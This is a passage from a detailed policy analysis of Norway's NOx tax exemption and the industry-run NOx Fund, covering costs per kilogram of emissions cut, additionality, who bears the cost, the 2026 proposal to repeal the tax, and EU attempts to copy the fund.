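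ESA also attributed the 46% rise in the tax between 2007 and 2018 to the exemption, on the theory that a government can set a higher tax if the firms it would hurt most can avoid paying it. But ESA didn't show that this had happened in Norway, and Grieg and colleagues say the tax has risen roughly in line with consumer prices.

### The extension to 2027

On 5 May 2022 the ministry and the organisations signed a supplement that extended the agreement and the tax exemption to 31 December 2027. It set an emission ceiling of 161,000 tonnes for 2026–2027, a yearly average 21% below the 2016 level. This ceiling is 11,510 tonnes lower than the previous period's, whereas each earlier reduction was 10,000 tonnes.

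The supplement also conceded 5,175 tonnes of leeway to the firms for 2024–2025. The 2017 agreement had removed the 3% margin for its final period, then 2024–2025. That made sense because the state would have had no later ceiling to correct an overshoot. When 2026–2027 became the final period, the stricter rule moved to those years, and the 3% margin applied again in 2024–2025.

Extending the tax exemption required approval from the EFTA Surveillance Authority (ESA). Norway applied on 16 May 2024, two years after signing the supplement, and ESA approved the exemption less than four weeks later. Norway had to show that a less distorting policy would not work as well. It had considered special emission standards for ships, stricter limits for industry, tradable emission quotas and a tax without exemptions. It rejected quotas because a few very large emitters might be able to control the price,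 and it argued that a tax without exemptions would have to be much higher to cut emissions effectively.

A month before Norway applied, Grieg and colleagues had told the environment ministry that a tax without exemptions would be the best alternative to the agreement. Like Norway, they thought that the tax at its existing rate would do less than the third agreement. They disagreed more with Norway about whether firms could afford a higher tax, and ESA again sided with Norway on that.

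ESA had a better argument on competition. Most other countries in the single market have no NOx tax, so the exemption mainly relieves firms in Norway of a disadvantage that Norway had created. This makes the aid less harmful to foreign competitors, but whether Norwegian taxpayers should give up the revenue is a separate question.

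## 2024: How much the fund achieved and at what cost

Whether Norway should keep giving up NOx tax revenue depends partly on how much more the fund has cut NOx emissions than firms would have done anyway. Between 2018 and 2024, the fund paid NOK 4.97 billion for 441 completed and verified measures. The fund estimates that these measures cut NOx emissions by 17,435 tonnes a year. Norway's Ministry of Finance cites these figures but warns that firms may have taken a measure even without the grant.

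### The cost of each kilogram

The fund's one-off grants came to NOK 285 per kilogram of yearly NOx reduction. That is about NOK 29 per kilogram removed if the equipment lasts ten years, or about NOK 19 if it lasts fifteen.

| Sector | Measures | Grants, NOK million | Estimated cut, tonnes a year | Grant per kg of yearly cut, NOK | Per kg over 10 years, NOK | Per kg over 15 years, NOK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
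| Shipping | 257 | 2,709 | 8,381 | 323 | 32 | 22 |
| Oil and gas | 61 | 1,042 | 3,938 | 265 | 26 | 18 |
| Fishing | 81 | 631 | 2,593 | 243 | 24 | 16 |
| Industry and mining | 41 | 589 | 2,524 | 234 | 23 | 16 |
| All, including one small railway project | 441 | 4,972 | 17,435 | 285 | 29 | 19 |

The tax was NOK 22–24 per kilogram from 2018 to 2023. The grants cost less than that per kilogram if the equipment lasts fifteen years, and more if it lasts ten. Including interest raises the cost of the grants, because the fund pays at the start for cuts that come later. At 4% interest, they cost NOK 26 per kilogram over fifteen years and NOK 35 over ten, which is above the tax in both cases.

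Firms also paid part of the cost themselves. The fund covered at most 70–80% of the cost of most equipment, so the measures must have cost at least NOK 356 per kilogram of yearly reduction, or NOK 36 per kilogram when spread over ten years of reductions. A firm facing only the tax would have had no reason to carry out a measure at that price unless the measure brought other benefits.

Grieg and colleagues calculated the full investment, including the firms' own share. The average ranged from about NOK 200 to NOK 1,100 per kilogram of yearly reduction, in 2022 prices. It tended to rise over time, which suggests that firms took the cheapest measures first. For 2022, they estimated a cost of about NOK 100 per kilogram removed over ten years, roughly four times the tax.

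That estimate counts the whole investment as a cost of removing NOx. A company that electrifies a ferry also saves fuel and emits less carbon dioxide (CO2), so only part of the investment should count. But the estimate omits running costs and the income a ship loses while it is in the yard. Some investments also cost more than the fund's records show, because nobody corrects the figure after the fund has paid. Grieg and colleagues think the true cost is lower than their estimate, mainly because most equipment probably lasts longer than ten years.

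An investment of NOK 100 per kilogram over ten years equals NOK 1,000 per kilogram of yearly reduction, while the average grant was NOK 285. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that the fund often paid much less than its maximum share. A firm that pays most of a project's cost itself usually has reasons other than the grant for going ahead.

### Evidence on additionality

These costs depend heavily on how many of the cuts would have happened without grants. If half would have, the fund paid NOK 570 for each extra kilogram of yearly reduction, or NOK 57 per kilogram over ten years.

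The most direct evidence comes from the evaluation's interviews, which included five member firms. Equinor, Norway's largest oil company, said it probably could not have built Hywind Tampen, an offshore wind farm, without the fund's support. The shipping company Ulvan Rederi thought the fund had brought new boat technology forward by ten years. These firms know their own investments well, but they also have an interest in keeping the grants.

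A better test would compare firms that received grants with similar firms that the fund turned down. If many of those turned down bought the equipment anyway, the grants probably caused fewer cuts than the fund's figures suggest. Grieg and colleagues had a database of all applications but did not make this comparison. It would have been difficult, because nearly all eligible applicants get support and the rest may differ from them in other ways.

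### Estimating emissions without the policy

The evaluation instead compares actual emissions with a counterfactual, an estimate of what emissions would have been if policy had stayed as it was in 2007. For each sector, Grieg and colleagues divided 2007 emissions by 2007 turnover, then multiplied the result by inflation-adjusted turnover in each later year. They assumed that emissions per krone of turnover would have fallen by 1% a year through general improvements in efficiency.

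Suppose a sector emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2007 and its turnover grew by 10% over the next ten years. With the yearly improvement of 1%, the method gives counterfactual emissions of about 99,500 tonnes. If the sector actually emitted 70,000 tonnes in 2017, the estimated effect of the policy is about 29,500 tonnes. With no general improvement the estimate would be 40,000 tonnes, and with an improvement of 2% a year it would be about 20,000.

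Emissions from taxable firms fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 2007 to about 90,000 in 2022. Over the whole period, they were an estimated 680,000 tonnes lower than in the counterfactual, or about 45,000 a year. Grieg and colleagues tested improvement rates of 0% and 2% and still found that emissions would have been higher without the policy. They stress that their estimate gives only a rough indication of the size of the policy's effect.

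The gap was largest in shipping, where actual emissions fell every year except 2022. Fishing vessels also made large cuts relative to their emissions, but emit much less in total. Ships and fishing vessels received most of the grants and could use relatively cheap SCR systems.

In the petroleum sector, actual emissions were close to counterfactual emissions, which suggests the policy had little effect there. This result is especially uncertain because the sector's turnover depends heavily on the oil price. If the price doubles, turnover can double without any platform producing more oil or NOx. Equinor is also so large that a change in how it reports emissions could alter the result for the whole sector.

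### Problems with the estimate

The assumed improvement of 1% a year is probably too low for engines. At constant turnover, emissions per krone must drop by 3.8% a year for total emissions to fall from 160,000 to 90,000 tonnes over fifteen years. Under this method, any drop beyond 1% a year counts as an effect of the NOx policy. Emissions from untaxed road traffic fell by more than 8% a year in the decade to 2024, though cars face stricter standards than ships and people replace them sooner.

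The starting figure of 160,000 tonnes is also hard to reconcile with the evaluation's revenue table. Firms paid NOK 2.27 billion in NOx tax for 2007, in 2022 prices. The tax of NOK 15 per kilogram was worth about NOK 22 in 2022 prices, so firms paid for roughly 103,000 tonnes. ESA's figure of NOK 1.6 billion a year in lost revenue, from 2008, implies almost the same amount. For 2022, the revenue table implies about 75,000 tonnes. Taxable emissions would then have fallen by about 28,000 tonnes between 2007 and 2022, rather than 70,000.

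The higher figures may include emissions that firms reported but did not owe tax on, though Grieg and colleagues do not explain the difference. They say Statistics Norway's emission figures lead to a similar conclusion. But if the 2007 figure is too high, the counterfactual is too high in every later year.

The timing of the estimated effect raises another doubt. The gap between counterfactual and actual emissions averaged 45,000 tonnes and was particularly large in the early years, except in 2008, when the financial crisis reduced turnover so much that counterfactual emissions fell below actual ones. But by the end of 2011, the measures firms had completed cut emissions by only about 20,000 tonnes a year, so grants for equipment can't explain most of the gap.

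The gap narrowed in later years. Grieg and colleagues connect this with stricter climate policy and better technology, which they think may reduce the need for a separate NOx policy. They may be right about the need, but they can't show it with their method. Cleaner technology should widen the gap, because it lowers actual emissions while the counterfactual improves by only 1% a year. The narrowing must therefore come mostly from changes in turnover.

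Grieg and colleagues also estimated the fund's effect by adding the cuts from its verified measures to actual emissions. This gives a total effect of 440,000 tonnes, or about 30,000 a year. This estimate is a better guide to what the grants achieved because it is based on particular pieces of equipment. It is probably still too high, since it counts measures that firms would have carried out anyway and cuts by ships that later sailed outside Norwegian waters. However, it leaves out any cuts that firms made to save on fees without receiving a grant.

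Some verified cuts can also disappear while the equipment is still on board. SCR accounts for about 40% of the verified reductions. Without a charge on NOx, owners have little reason to keep buying the urea it needs. Gas-fuelled ships account for another 12%. Many can also run on conventional fuel, and many owners switched to it when the war in Ukraine made gas more expensive. Cuts from energy savings and electrification last longer because these measures usually lower the owner's fuel bill.

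### Other reasons why emissions fell

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, limits NOx from new ship engines. Its strictest limit is 80% below earlier levels and has applied to new ships in Norwegian waters since 2021. Grieg and colleagues suggest that IMO rules may help explain why their main estimate is higher than the one based on the fund's measures. But the strictest limit came too late to explain the large gap in the early years, and it affects emissions only as owners replace old ships and engines.

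Public ferry contracts also reduced emissions. The fund doesn't pay for equipment that a contract requires, so its figures should exclude these cuts. But the cuts still lower actual emissions, which increases the effect in the evaluation's main estimate.

The effect of carbon pricing varies by sector. The fund's oil and gas projects from 2018 to 2024 made up 23% of the estimated NOx cuts but 67% of the CO2 cuts. The next table shows what an average project would gain over ten years for each kilogram cut from its yearly NOx emissions. It assumes a carbon price of NOK 1,000 per tonne, close to Norway's carbon tax in 2023, and uses the fund's fees for that year.

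| Sector | CO2 avoided per kg of NOx, kg | Carbon costs saved, NOK | Fund fees saved, NOK | Grant, NOK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas | 128 | 1,280 | 170 | 265 |
| Shipping | 23 | 230 | 110 | 323 |
| Industry and mining | 16 | 160 | 110 | 234 |
| Fishing | 5 | 50 | 110 | 243 |

Oil companies saved about three times as much on carbon costs as they gained from the grant and the saved fees together, so many of their projects might have gone ahead without the fund. In fishing, savings on carbon costs were small, so projects are more likely to have depended on the grants. Savings varied widely around these averages because some projects, such as installing an SCR system, save no fuel.

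Changes in activity also affect emissions. In the decade to 2024, national emissions from fishing fell by 1,582 tonnes, less than the 2,593 tonnes the fund attributes to its fishing projects since 2018. Perhaps vessels fished more, some of the cuts fell outside the national statistics, or the fund's estimate is too high. Oil and gas emissions fell by 16,567 tonnes over the same decade, about four times the cut from the fund's projects since 2018. Earlier grants may explain a little of the difference, but most of it probably has other causes.

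### How the evaluation ranked the options

The environment ministry asked for a comparison of four options: the third agreement, the first two agreements, the existing tax without exemptions, and neither a tax nor an agreement. The table gives the evaluation's rankings, where 1 is best.

| Option | Cuts in emissions | Certainty of meeting the target | Cost-effectiveness | Burden on firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
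| Third agreement | 1 | 1 | 2–3 | 3 |
| First two agreements | 2–3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 |
| Existing tax without exemptions | 2–3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Neither tax nor agreement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Grieg and colleagues rank the third agreement first on both emissions and certainty. They call the tax without exemptions, which nobody has tested, the best alternative to the current scheme, but they mean the best of the other three options. They don't show that it would be better than the third agreement.

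Even the narrower conclusion depends on how much weight each column gets. The tax does better than the first two agreements on certainty and cost-effectiveness but imposes a heavier burden on firms. The evaluation gives no explicit weights for these results.

The tax's top ranking for cost-effectiveness is based on theory. The evaluation has no data on firms' marginal abatement costs to test it, and Grieg and colleagues call for a new study of actual costs. At its existing rate, the tax would also have been cheap partly because it would have cut emissions less. Firms would have had little reason to carry out the measures costing around NOK 100 per kilogram that the fund supported in 2022. Making those cuts would have required a much higher tax, which was not one of the four options.

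Tradable emission quotas weren't on the list either. Grieg and colleagues note that quotas would be cost-effective and would guarantee a given level of emissions. If the state gave the quotas away, the money would also stay within industry, as it does now.

Comparing the tax with having no policy requires knowing how much harm the extra NOx would do. Grieg and colleagues value the policy's health benefits so far at NOK 16 billion to NOK 278 billion. The range is wide because they apply values from NOK 23 to NOK 409 per kilogram to their estimate of 680,000 tonnes. Using 440,000 tonnes instead would give a range of NOK 10 billion to NOK 180 billion.

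The lower end is more relevant, since most of the cuts came from ships and fishing vessels that emit far from towns. But Norwegian guidelines for such areas use the NOx tax as the value of the damage, so it would be circular to judge whether the tax is worthwhile by that value. A United Nations estimate puts the damage in Norway at €4.40 per kilogram, or about NOK 40 in 2015 prices. At that value, the NOx cuts alone justified the cost of many of the earlier measures, but not of a measure costing NOK 100 per kilogram.

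The fund's projects also cut CO2 emissions. Grieg and colleagues put the cut at about 3 million tonnes a year and value it at NOK 25 billion a year. That implies a price of more than NOK 8,000 per tonne, several times Norway's carbon tax, so the NOK 25 billion figure is probably wrong. The 3 million tonnes also includes cuts from projects that firms had not yet carried out. The fund estimates that projects completed from 2018 to 2024 cut emissions by about 755,000 tonnes a year.

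### Who pays

The evaluation's revenue table makes it possible to see where the forgone tax, about NOK 2 billion a year, went from 2008 to 2022.

| 2008–2022 | NOK billion, 2022 prices |
|---|---|
| Tax firms would have owed without the exemption | 30.7 |
| Tax they paid | 2.0 |
| Fees they paid to the fund | 13.2 |
| Reduction in their total payments | 15.5 |

Firms therefore kept more than half of the lost revenue rather than paying it into the fund. This calculation assumes that emissions would have been the same under the full tax.

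The exemption gives all firms the same relief per kilogram of NOx, but some needed it much more than others. The extra cost of the full tax would have been larger than operating profit for 6% of profitable shipping companies, and less than 13% of operating profit for three out of four.

Oil companies' higher fees help pay for NOx cuts in other industries. In 2022 the companies paid NOK 596 million into the fund and received less than NOK 2 million. That payout was unusually low, since oil and gas projects received about NOK 1 billion in total from 2018 to 2024.

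The state bears much of this transfer. It directly owns about a third of Norway's oil and gas reserves, so Grieg and colleagues attribute NOK 198 million of the 2022 transfer to it. Other industries pay 22% tax on this money when they receive it as grants, which reduces the state's loss to about NOK 155 million. The other NOK 396 million came from oil companies, whose profits the state taxes at 78%. Moving that money to firms taxed at 22% costs the state 56% of it, or about NOK 222 million. The state's total loss was about NOK 376 million, nearly two-thirds of the transfer.

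Adding this loss to the NOK 2 billion requires an adjustment, because a firm that pays NOx tax has less profit left for the state to tax. The effect is especially large for oil companies. Finansdepartementet estimates that the exemption cost NOK 860 million in the petroleum sector and NOK 850 million elsewhere in 2025. If firms could deduct the NOx tax and paid normal profit taxes, the state would have kept only about NOK 790 million of that NOK 1.71 billion. Adding the loss from the transfer in 2022 brings the net cost to the state to roughly NOK 1.2 billion a year.

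### Administrative costs

The fund spends about NOK 20 million a year on administration, including its five or six employees and services from DNV and other consultants. This is about 2% of the roughly NOK 1 billion it collects each year. The tax administration assigns about one full-time employee to the NOx tax, and the Norwegian Environment Agency assigns less than one to the tax and the agreement together.

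Grieg and colleagues estimate that the 726 firms that reported emissions in 2022 each spent about half a working week on reporting, or seven person-years in total. This estimate is probably too low if it is meant to include measurement. Equinor alone expected to need about five person-years in 2024 and 2025 to measure, follow up and report its emissions under a new government requirement. The drilling company Transocean spends about a week and a half a year.

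A tax without exemptions would save the fund's costs but require more work from the state. The tax administration does not check the emissions firms report, because errors by exempt firms cost the state no revenue. If every firm paid the tax, the administration expects it would need at least one more full-time employee, and possibly several. It would also lose the help of the fund, which now checks firms' figures and advises them how to report.

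## 2026: The proposal to repeal the tax

On 8 April 2026, Norway's finance ministry asked for views on whether to abolish the NOx tax. According to the ministry, the tax exists to meet Norway's international limits on NOx. Norway meets its present limit easily and will probably meet the next one too, so it may no longer need the tax. The ministry suggested two possible end dates: 1 January 2028, the day after the NOx Agreement and ESA's approval of the exemption expire, and 1 January 2030, when Norway expects a stricter limit to take effect.

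### The next limit and the forecast

The stricter limit comes from a 2016 EU directive that is not yet part of the EEA agreement. Norway intends to offer a 53% cut in NOx emissions from its 2005 level, which would allow about 99,000 tonnes a year from 2030. It emitted 120,531 tonnes in 2024, so it would have to cut about 21,500 tonnes in six years.

The ministry's paper uses the 2025 budget's forecast of 91,200 tonnes of emissions in 2030 and 58,900 in 2040. In the forecast, cars with combustion engines gradually disappear and ships switch to cleaner technology. Two years earlier the ministry had expected 96,500 tonnes in 2030, and actual emissions in 2023 and 2024 were lower than even the newer forecast. The ministry planned to update the forecast again in October 2026.

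On these figures, Norway would be 7,800 tonnes below the limit in 2030. But the forecast assumes August 2024 policies, with the NOx tax still in force, so it can't show that Norway would meet the limit without the tax. The ministry concedes that repeal would weaken firms' incentives and could raise emissions somewhat, but doesn't estimate by how much. It expects stronger climate policy to help, because electrifying a ferry or an oil platform removes NOx as well as CO2.

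The ministry's definition of the tax's purpose also leaves out the damage NOx does when emissions are below the limit. At the United Nations estimate of about NOK 40 per kilogram, every extra 1,000 tonnes causes about NOK 40 million of harm.

### Why the fund depends on the tax

The state collects only about NOK 45 million a year from the tax outside the offshore petroleum sector and about NOK 1 million within it, while the fund collects about NOK 1 billion. The fund can collect this much only because firms that leave it must pay the tax, which is NOK 26.94 per kilogram of NOx in 2026. If the tax were repealed, firms could leave the fund without having to pay anything.

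After repeal, some firms might want to stay in the fund in the hope of a grant, but those that pay in more than they get back, especially the oil companies, would have good reason to leave. Without the oil companies, the fund would lose more than half its income and would have to cut grants or raise fees for everyone else, giving more firms a reason to leave. The ministry accepts that repeal would remove the basis for both the agreement and the fund.

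The ministry puts the treasury's loss from repeal at NOK 45 million in tax. But the state would probably gain overall if the fund closed, because the fund's transfer from oil companies to other industries cost the state about NOK 376 million in 2022. Repeal would also save paperwork for the 711 firms registered for the tax, which must file a return every quarter even if they are exempt.

### What industry asked for

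Two of the organisations behind the agreement accept that the tax should end, but not before 2030. Norsk Industri, the federation of manufacturing companies, agrees in its reply, *Kvittering på innsendt svar på Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften* (2026), that the tax has largely served its purpose, provided that carbon pricing and other climate measures continue. But it warns that closing the fund would make Norway's limits harder to meet, because firms would probably drop planned projects. It wants the agreement to continue through 2028 and 2029 while the authorities decide which parts of the fund to keep in future policy.

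Offshore Norge (2026), which represents the oil and gas industry, asks for the same two-year extension. It thinks there is a good chance that Norway will miss the 2030 limit if the tax ends in 2028. If the state keeps the tax permanently, Offshore Norge wants to keep the agreement too. It also argues that firms shouldn't have to pay the agreement's penalty if a change in policy pushes emissions over the ceiling for 2026–2027.

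Industry wants to go on paying about NOK 1 billion a year, even though the ministry is offering to let it stop, partly because many firms are counting on grants the fund has already promised. Oil companies can expect little of that money, but if they can deduct the fee from profits taxed at 78%, each krone they pay costs them only NOK 0.22. Industry may also fear what the state would do if Norway missed the limit. Norsk Industri mentions uncertainty about future NOx policy as one of the risks of early repeal.

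### Would ships stop cleaning their exhaust?

The main evidence against repeal in 2028 is an analysis DNV did for the NOx Fund in spring 2026. According to Offshore Norge, DNV found that about 20,000 tonnes of the yearly cuts from existing projects would probably be lost without the tax and the agreement, mainly because shipowners would stop buying urea for their SCR systems. Shipowners might also run ships that can use either gas or diesel on diesel whenever it is cheaper. Firms might not carry out planned projects that would cut another 3,500–6,500 tonnes a year.

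The ship in the earlier example shows why owners might stop using their SCR systems. Its system removes 56 tonnes of NOx a year and uses about 1.6 kilograms of a 40% urea solution for each kilogram removed. Assuming the solution costs NOK 4 per kilogram, the owner spends about NOK 6.50 per kilogram of NOx, or NOK 364,000 a year. At the 2023 fee of NOK 11 per kilogram, the system saves the owner NOK 616,000 a year in payments to the fund, so it is worth running. With no fee and no tax, the owner would save NOK 364,000 a year by switching it off. High running costs had already led some owners to stop using equipment that the earlier NOxRED grants paid for.

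Climate policy doesn't change this calculation, because an SCR system doesn't save fuel and a carbon tax gives the owner no reason to buy urea. In some cases, climate policy could increase NOx emissions. Offshore Norge points out that greater use of ammonia, a carbon-free fuel that contains nitrogen, could affect Norway's NOx emissions.

The next table adds DNV's figures to the ministry's forecast for 2030.

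| Assumption | Emissions in 2030, tonnes | Compared with a limit of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's forecast, with the tax kept | 91,200 | 7,800 below |
| Half of the 20,000 tonnes lapses | 101,200 | 2,200 above |
| All of the 20,000 tonnes lapses | 111,200 | 12,200 above |
| All of it lapses and firms drop the planned projects | 114,700–117,700 | 15,700–18,700 above |

Norway would stay within the limit only if no more than 39% of the 20,000 tonnes came back.

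DNV's figure may well be too high. Domestic shipping and fishing together emitted about 26,800 tonnes in 2024. SCR systems on ships removed an average of 64% of the NOx in the fund's earlier checks. If they still do, the ships that have them would need to be emitting about 11,000 tonnes now, or two-fifths of the total, for switching the systems off to add 20,000 tonnes. That is a large share, even if some of the systems are on rigs or in factories. Owners will also have scrapped some of these ships by 2030. The ministry's forecast already assumes that cleaner ships will replace many old ones, so adding the full 20,000 tonnes to it probably counts some emissions twice. DNV also has an interest in the outcome, because it works for the fund.

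But the ministry's emissions forecast may be too low. In an earlier consultation on the EU directive, several respondents thought the forecast was too optimistic about how quickly ships that meet the strictest international NOx standard would enter service. Offshore Norge refers to the NOx Fund's reply of 29 June 2026 for why actual emissions may be higher than the ministry assumes.

The recent trend is not very reassuring either. National emissions have fallen by about 7,000 tonnes a year over the past decade. The fund credits its projects with cuts of about 2,500 tonnes a year from 2018 to 2024. If emissions fell by only the other 4,500 tonnes a year, they would reach about 93,500 tonnes in 2030, even if no existing cuts lapsed. Norway would therefore miss the limit even if DNV's estimate were twice the true figure.

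A much lower tax might be enough to keep the SCR systems running. At the assumed urea price, a tax of NOK 10 per kilogram of NOx would make it cheaper to run a system than to switch it off, though owners would also have to replace worn catalysts. The tax would be lower than either of the fund's 2023 fees, but firms would no longer receive grants. The ministry asked only whether to keep or abolish the tax.

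### Two more years, and the money left over

Keeping the tax until 2030 would postpone the problem to the first year of the new limit, when emissions would rise if owners stopped buying urea once the tax ended. The extra two years would help only if the fund used them to secure emission cuts that would last without the tax.

Offshore Norge suggests that the fund could replace more engines, so that ships would have low emissions without any further incentive. It could also attach longer conditions to new grants, such as requiring firms to use the equipment until 2035. Replacing all 20,000 tonnes with new projects would cost NOK 5.7 billion at the fund's average grant of NOK 285 per kilogram of yearly reduction, compared with about NOK 2 billion in fees over the two years. Paying for urea would be much cheaper, at about NOK 130 million a year if all 20,000 tonnes came from SCR and urea stayed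 at the assumed price.

The fund may have money for urea even if the tax ends in 2028. Under the NOx Agreement, the business organisations must make sure that all capital left when the agreement ends is spent on cutting NOx, so firms can't share it out and the state doesn't get it back. The fund's equity was about NOK 3.75 billion in 2024, according to its company database entry, *Næringslivets NOx-fond (forening)*. The fund has probably promised much of this to projects, but every NOK 1 billion left over could pay for seven or eight years of urea.

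The business organisations would decide whether to close the association or keep it going, perhaps under new rules. Without the tax, the state could no longer threaten to withdraw the exemption if they spent the money badly, so it would have to rely on the contract.

### What the full tax would cost firms

The state could also keep the tax after 2027 but let the agreement expire, which would leave every firm paying the full rate. The NOx Fund had already gathered evidence against that option. It ordered a study as part of its negotiations with the state, according to *Consequences of increased NOx tax as an alternative to extended environmental agreement* (2024), a project announcement from the consultancy Vista Analyse.

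*Næringsmessige konsekvenser av økt NOx-avgift* (Skjelvik, Lie and Hoel-Holt, 2024) calculates how tax rates of NOK 25.60, NOK 35 and NOK 65 per kilogram would have affected operating profit. The lowest is roughly the actual 2024 rate. The calculations cover 180 fishing vessels in 2021, and 1,427 ships and 34 mobile rigs in 2022. They subtract the fees firms would no longer pay to the fund, so the lowest rate would raise firms' payments by NOK 15.10 per kilogram in shipping and fishing and NOK 9.10 in oil and gas.

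| Type of vessel | Estimated effect on average profitability |
|---|---|
| Coastal shrimp trawlers | Already making a small loss; margin falls to about −26% at NOK 65 |
| Other fishing vessels in the study | Still profitable at NOK 65 |
| Bulk carriers | Average margin falls to zero at NOK 25.60; average profit turns into a loss between NOK 35 and 65 |
| Ships carrying wheeled cargo, and car ferries | Loss at NOK 65 |
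| Cruise ships | Clear loss at NOK 25 or more |
| Offshore service vessels and mobile rigs | Still profitable at NOK 65 |

High-speed passenger boats would have barely made a profit on average, and many would have lost money. Skjelvik and colleagues also warn that a high tax could move some freight from ships to lorries. They note that even a firm that stays profitable may earn too little to replace its equipment.

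The result for shrimp trawlers is the most dramatic but probably the least reliable. Skjelvik and colleagues had no emission figures for each type of fishing vessel, so they used the fleet average, although shrimp trawlers average only 16.4 metres in length and the other groups average more than 33. The reported margins imply that each trawler emits about 21 tonnes of NOx a year, which would mean burning roughly 600 tonnes of fuel. That is hard to believe of a boat with about NOK 5 million in yearly revenue. Many of these trawlers may not owe the tax, since it applies only to engines above 750 kilowatts. The study left out most other coastal vessels shorter than 21 metres to allow for that threshold.

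The table of assumptions also appears to contain an arithmetical error. A tax of NOK 65 minus the oil and gas fee of NOK 16.50 is NOK 48.50, but the study gives NOK 44.50. This probably doesn't affect the conclusion, because the offshore vessels and rigs could have paid even more.

Skjelvik and colleagues acknowledge that profits in fishing and in oil and gas were unusually high in the years the study covers, so both industries would find the tax harder to pay in a normal year. In an earlier version of the study, based on 2014, several types of fishing vessel would have made a loss at NOK 60. But the calculations assume that firms would go on emitting as much as before, which overstates the cost for any firm that could cut its emissions cheaply.

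Even in a study the fund paid for, the tax at its 2024 rate causes serious trouble for only a few types of vessel, which fits what Grieg and colleagues found. The study is much better support for giving some shipping companies relief than for exempting the oil industry.

### The 2027 budget

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the government has decided whether to repeal the tax. It presented its 2027 budget in October, and Labour, the governing party, reached a settlement on it with four other parties on 25 November.

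Some of the year's climate decisions support the ministry's argument that climate policy will keep NOx down, and others weaken it. According to *Budsjettet har krympet* (Schwebs, 2026), the government proposed NOK 4.1 billion for Enova, the state agency that supports new climate and energy technology, which is NOK 3.8 billion less than in 2026. Enova and the NOx Fund sometimes pay for different parts of the same ship, so shipowners could lose much of their support from both within a short time.

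Carbon taxes have also come under pressure. In March, parliament temporarily lowered some CO2 tax rates, according to the government's revised budget (Regjeringen, 2026). On 6 October, a majority in parliament asked the government to scrap the CO2 tax for the fishing fleet. The Centre Party voted for this even though it thought the decision would not remove the tax (Tveit and Krumsvik, 2026).

Other measures are stricter than the policies in the forecast. Klima- og miljødepartementet's *Forskrift om krav til klimagassintensitet for skip* (2026), a regulation adopted in May, sets greenhouse gas requirements for ships that serve the offshore oil industry. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forbud mot fossilt brensel foreslås for deler av norsk industri* (2026) describes a proposal to ban oil and gas for indirect heating in part of industry from 2030. In *Budsjettavtale om statsbudsjettet for 2027* (2026),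 the five parties ask the government to set a target for raising the offshore carbon price in the years up to 2035. These measures could reduce NOx by cutting fuel use, but none would pay for urea.

The government still has time to repeal the tax from 2028. Parliament adopts the tax anew each year, so it could leave the tax out of the 2028 budget when it votes in late 2027. Extending the agreement to 2030 would take more preparation, because the state and the business organisations would have to agree on new terms and ESA would have to approve the exemption again before the end of 2027. The last extension took two years from signature to approval. Firms considering a new engine or gas-fuelled ship need an answer sooner, because they qualify for payment only once the work is finished, which may be after the agreement ends.

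## Attempts to copy the fund for carbon dioxide and shipping research

The NOx Fund had several advantages that a fund elsewhere might lack. Norway already taxed NOx, and firms would have had little reason to pay the fund's fees without the tax. Ships could cut NOx with equipment already on the market, such as selective catalytic reduction (SCR) systems. Member firms shared a target and faced a penalty for missing it, and the state trusted business organisations with the money. Since 2011, officials and industry groups have proposed at least three similar funds, none of which was set up.

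### The European Commission's suggestion of 2011

In July 2011 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed stricter sulphur limits for ships. From 2015, ships in the Baltic, the North Sea and the English Channel would have to use fuel with at most 0.1% sulphur or clean their exhaust to the same standard. The Commission's staff paper *Pollutant Emission Reduction from Maritime Transport and the Sustainable Waterborne Transport Toolbox* (September 2011) listed ways to help shipowners adapt. In one sentence, it said officials would explore ways to encourage industry and the public sector to set up and manage a fund like Norway's NOx Fund, which would charge operators for emissions and spend the money on abatement and research.

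The paper did not specify a fee, a target or a reason for shipowners to join. In 2012 Høibye quoted the sentence promising to explore the idea, but put it under the heading "EU want more NOx-funds", which made it sound like a policy.

Sulphur was also a poor fit for such a fund because the new limit was compulsory. Shipowners had to meet it with or without a fund, and the NOx Fund doesn't pay for legally required cuts. EU state aid rules similarly allowed investment aid mainly for ships that went beyond the standard or met it early. Technology was not the obstacle, since exhaust scrubbers could remove more than 99% of sulphur oxides, and the paper expected them to pay for themselves fairly quickly compared with buying cleaner fuel.

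The European Commission's *First Progress report on the implementation of the Commission Staff Working Paper* (2013) lists 28 follow-up actions, none of which is a fund like Norway's. Most of them concern gas as a fuel, scrubbers, research and better use of existing EU money. The European Investment Bank offered loans for cleaner ships, but only of €50 million or more, and few shipowners applied. One of the 28 actions was to explore combining several upgrades into one loan. Small shipowners didn't need this under the NOx Fund, because it gave grants to individual ships.

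The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013), which compared ways to cut CO2 emissions from ships using EU ports, cited the NOx Fund as a precedent and described two possible funds. Ships could join the first voluntarily by paying a fixed contribution per tonne of CO2. The second would be compulsory and would have to buy emission allowances or credits if its members' total emissions exceeded a target.

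| Policy | Emissions in 2030, million tonnes of CO2 | Net saving for shipping up to 2030, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 223.0 | 0 |
| Monitoring of emissions only | 218.5 | 8.8 |
| Tax on emissions | 186.8 | 26.9 |
| Voluntary fund with a fixed contribution | 186.8 | 26.9 |
| Compulsory fund with a target | 186.8 | 22.6 |
| Emissions trading within shipping only | 175.7 | 47.3 |

The savings come from burning less fuel. The tax and the voluntary fund have identical results because the Commission assumed both would charge the same amount, rising from about €9 per tonne in 2020 to about €36 in 2030. The figures therefore don't show what the fund's grants would have added.

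The Commission also didn't test the low fee that made the NOx Fund attractive to firms. It estimated that auctioning emission allowances to ships would raise around €30 billion up to 2030, while making ships more efficient would need only about €3 billion in extra investment. A fund charging similar amounts would have collected far more than it could spend on equipment, so it could probably have charged much less. But a low fee would have given ships less reason to sail slowly, one of the cheap measures on the Commission's list.

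The main thing missing was a tax or rule that ships could avoid by joining. The Commission acknowledged that a voluntary fund would need one, such as a speed limit or emissions trading, and the EU had neither for international shipping. A tax on fuel sales would not have worked well, because ships can refuel outside the EU. The Commission expected ships to avoid the tax on 55–90% of the emissions it was meant to cover.

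In the Commission's public consultation, 68% of respondents wanted a public body to manage the fund, and environmental groups opposed management by industry.

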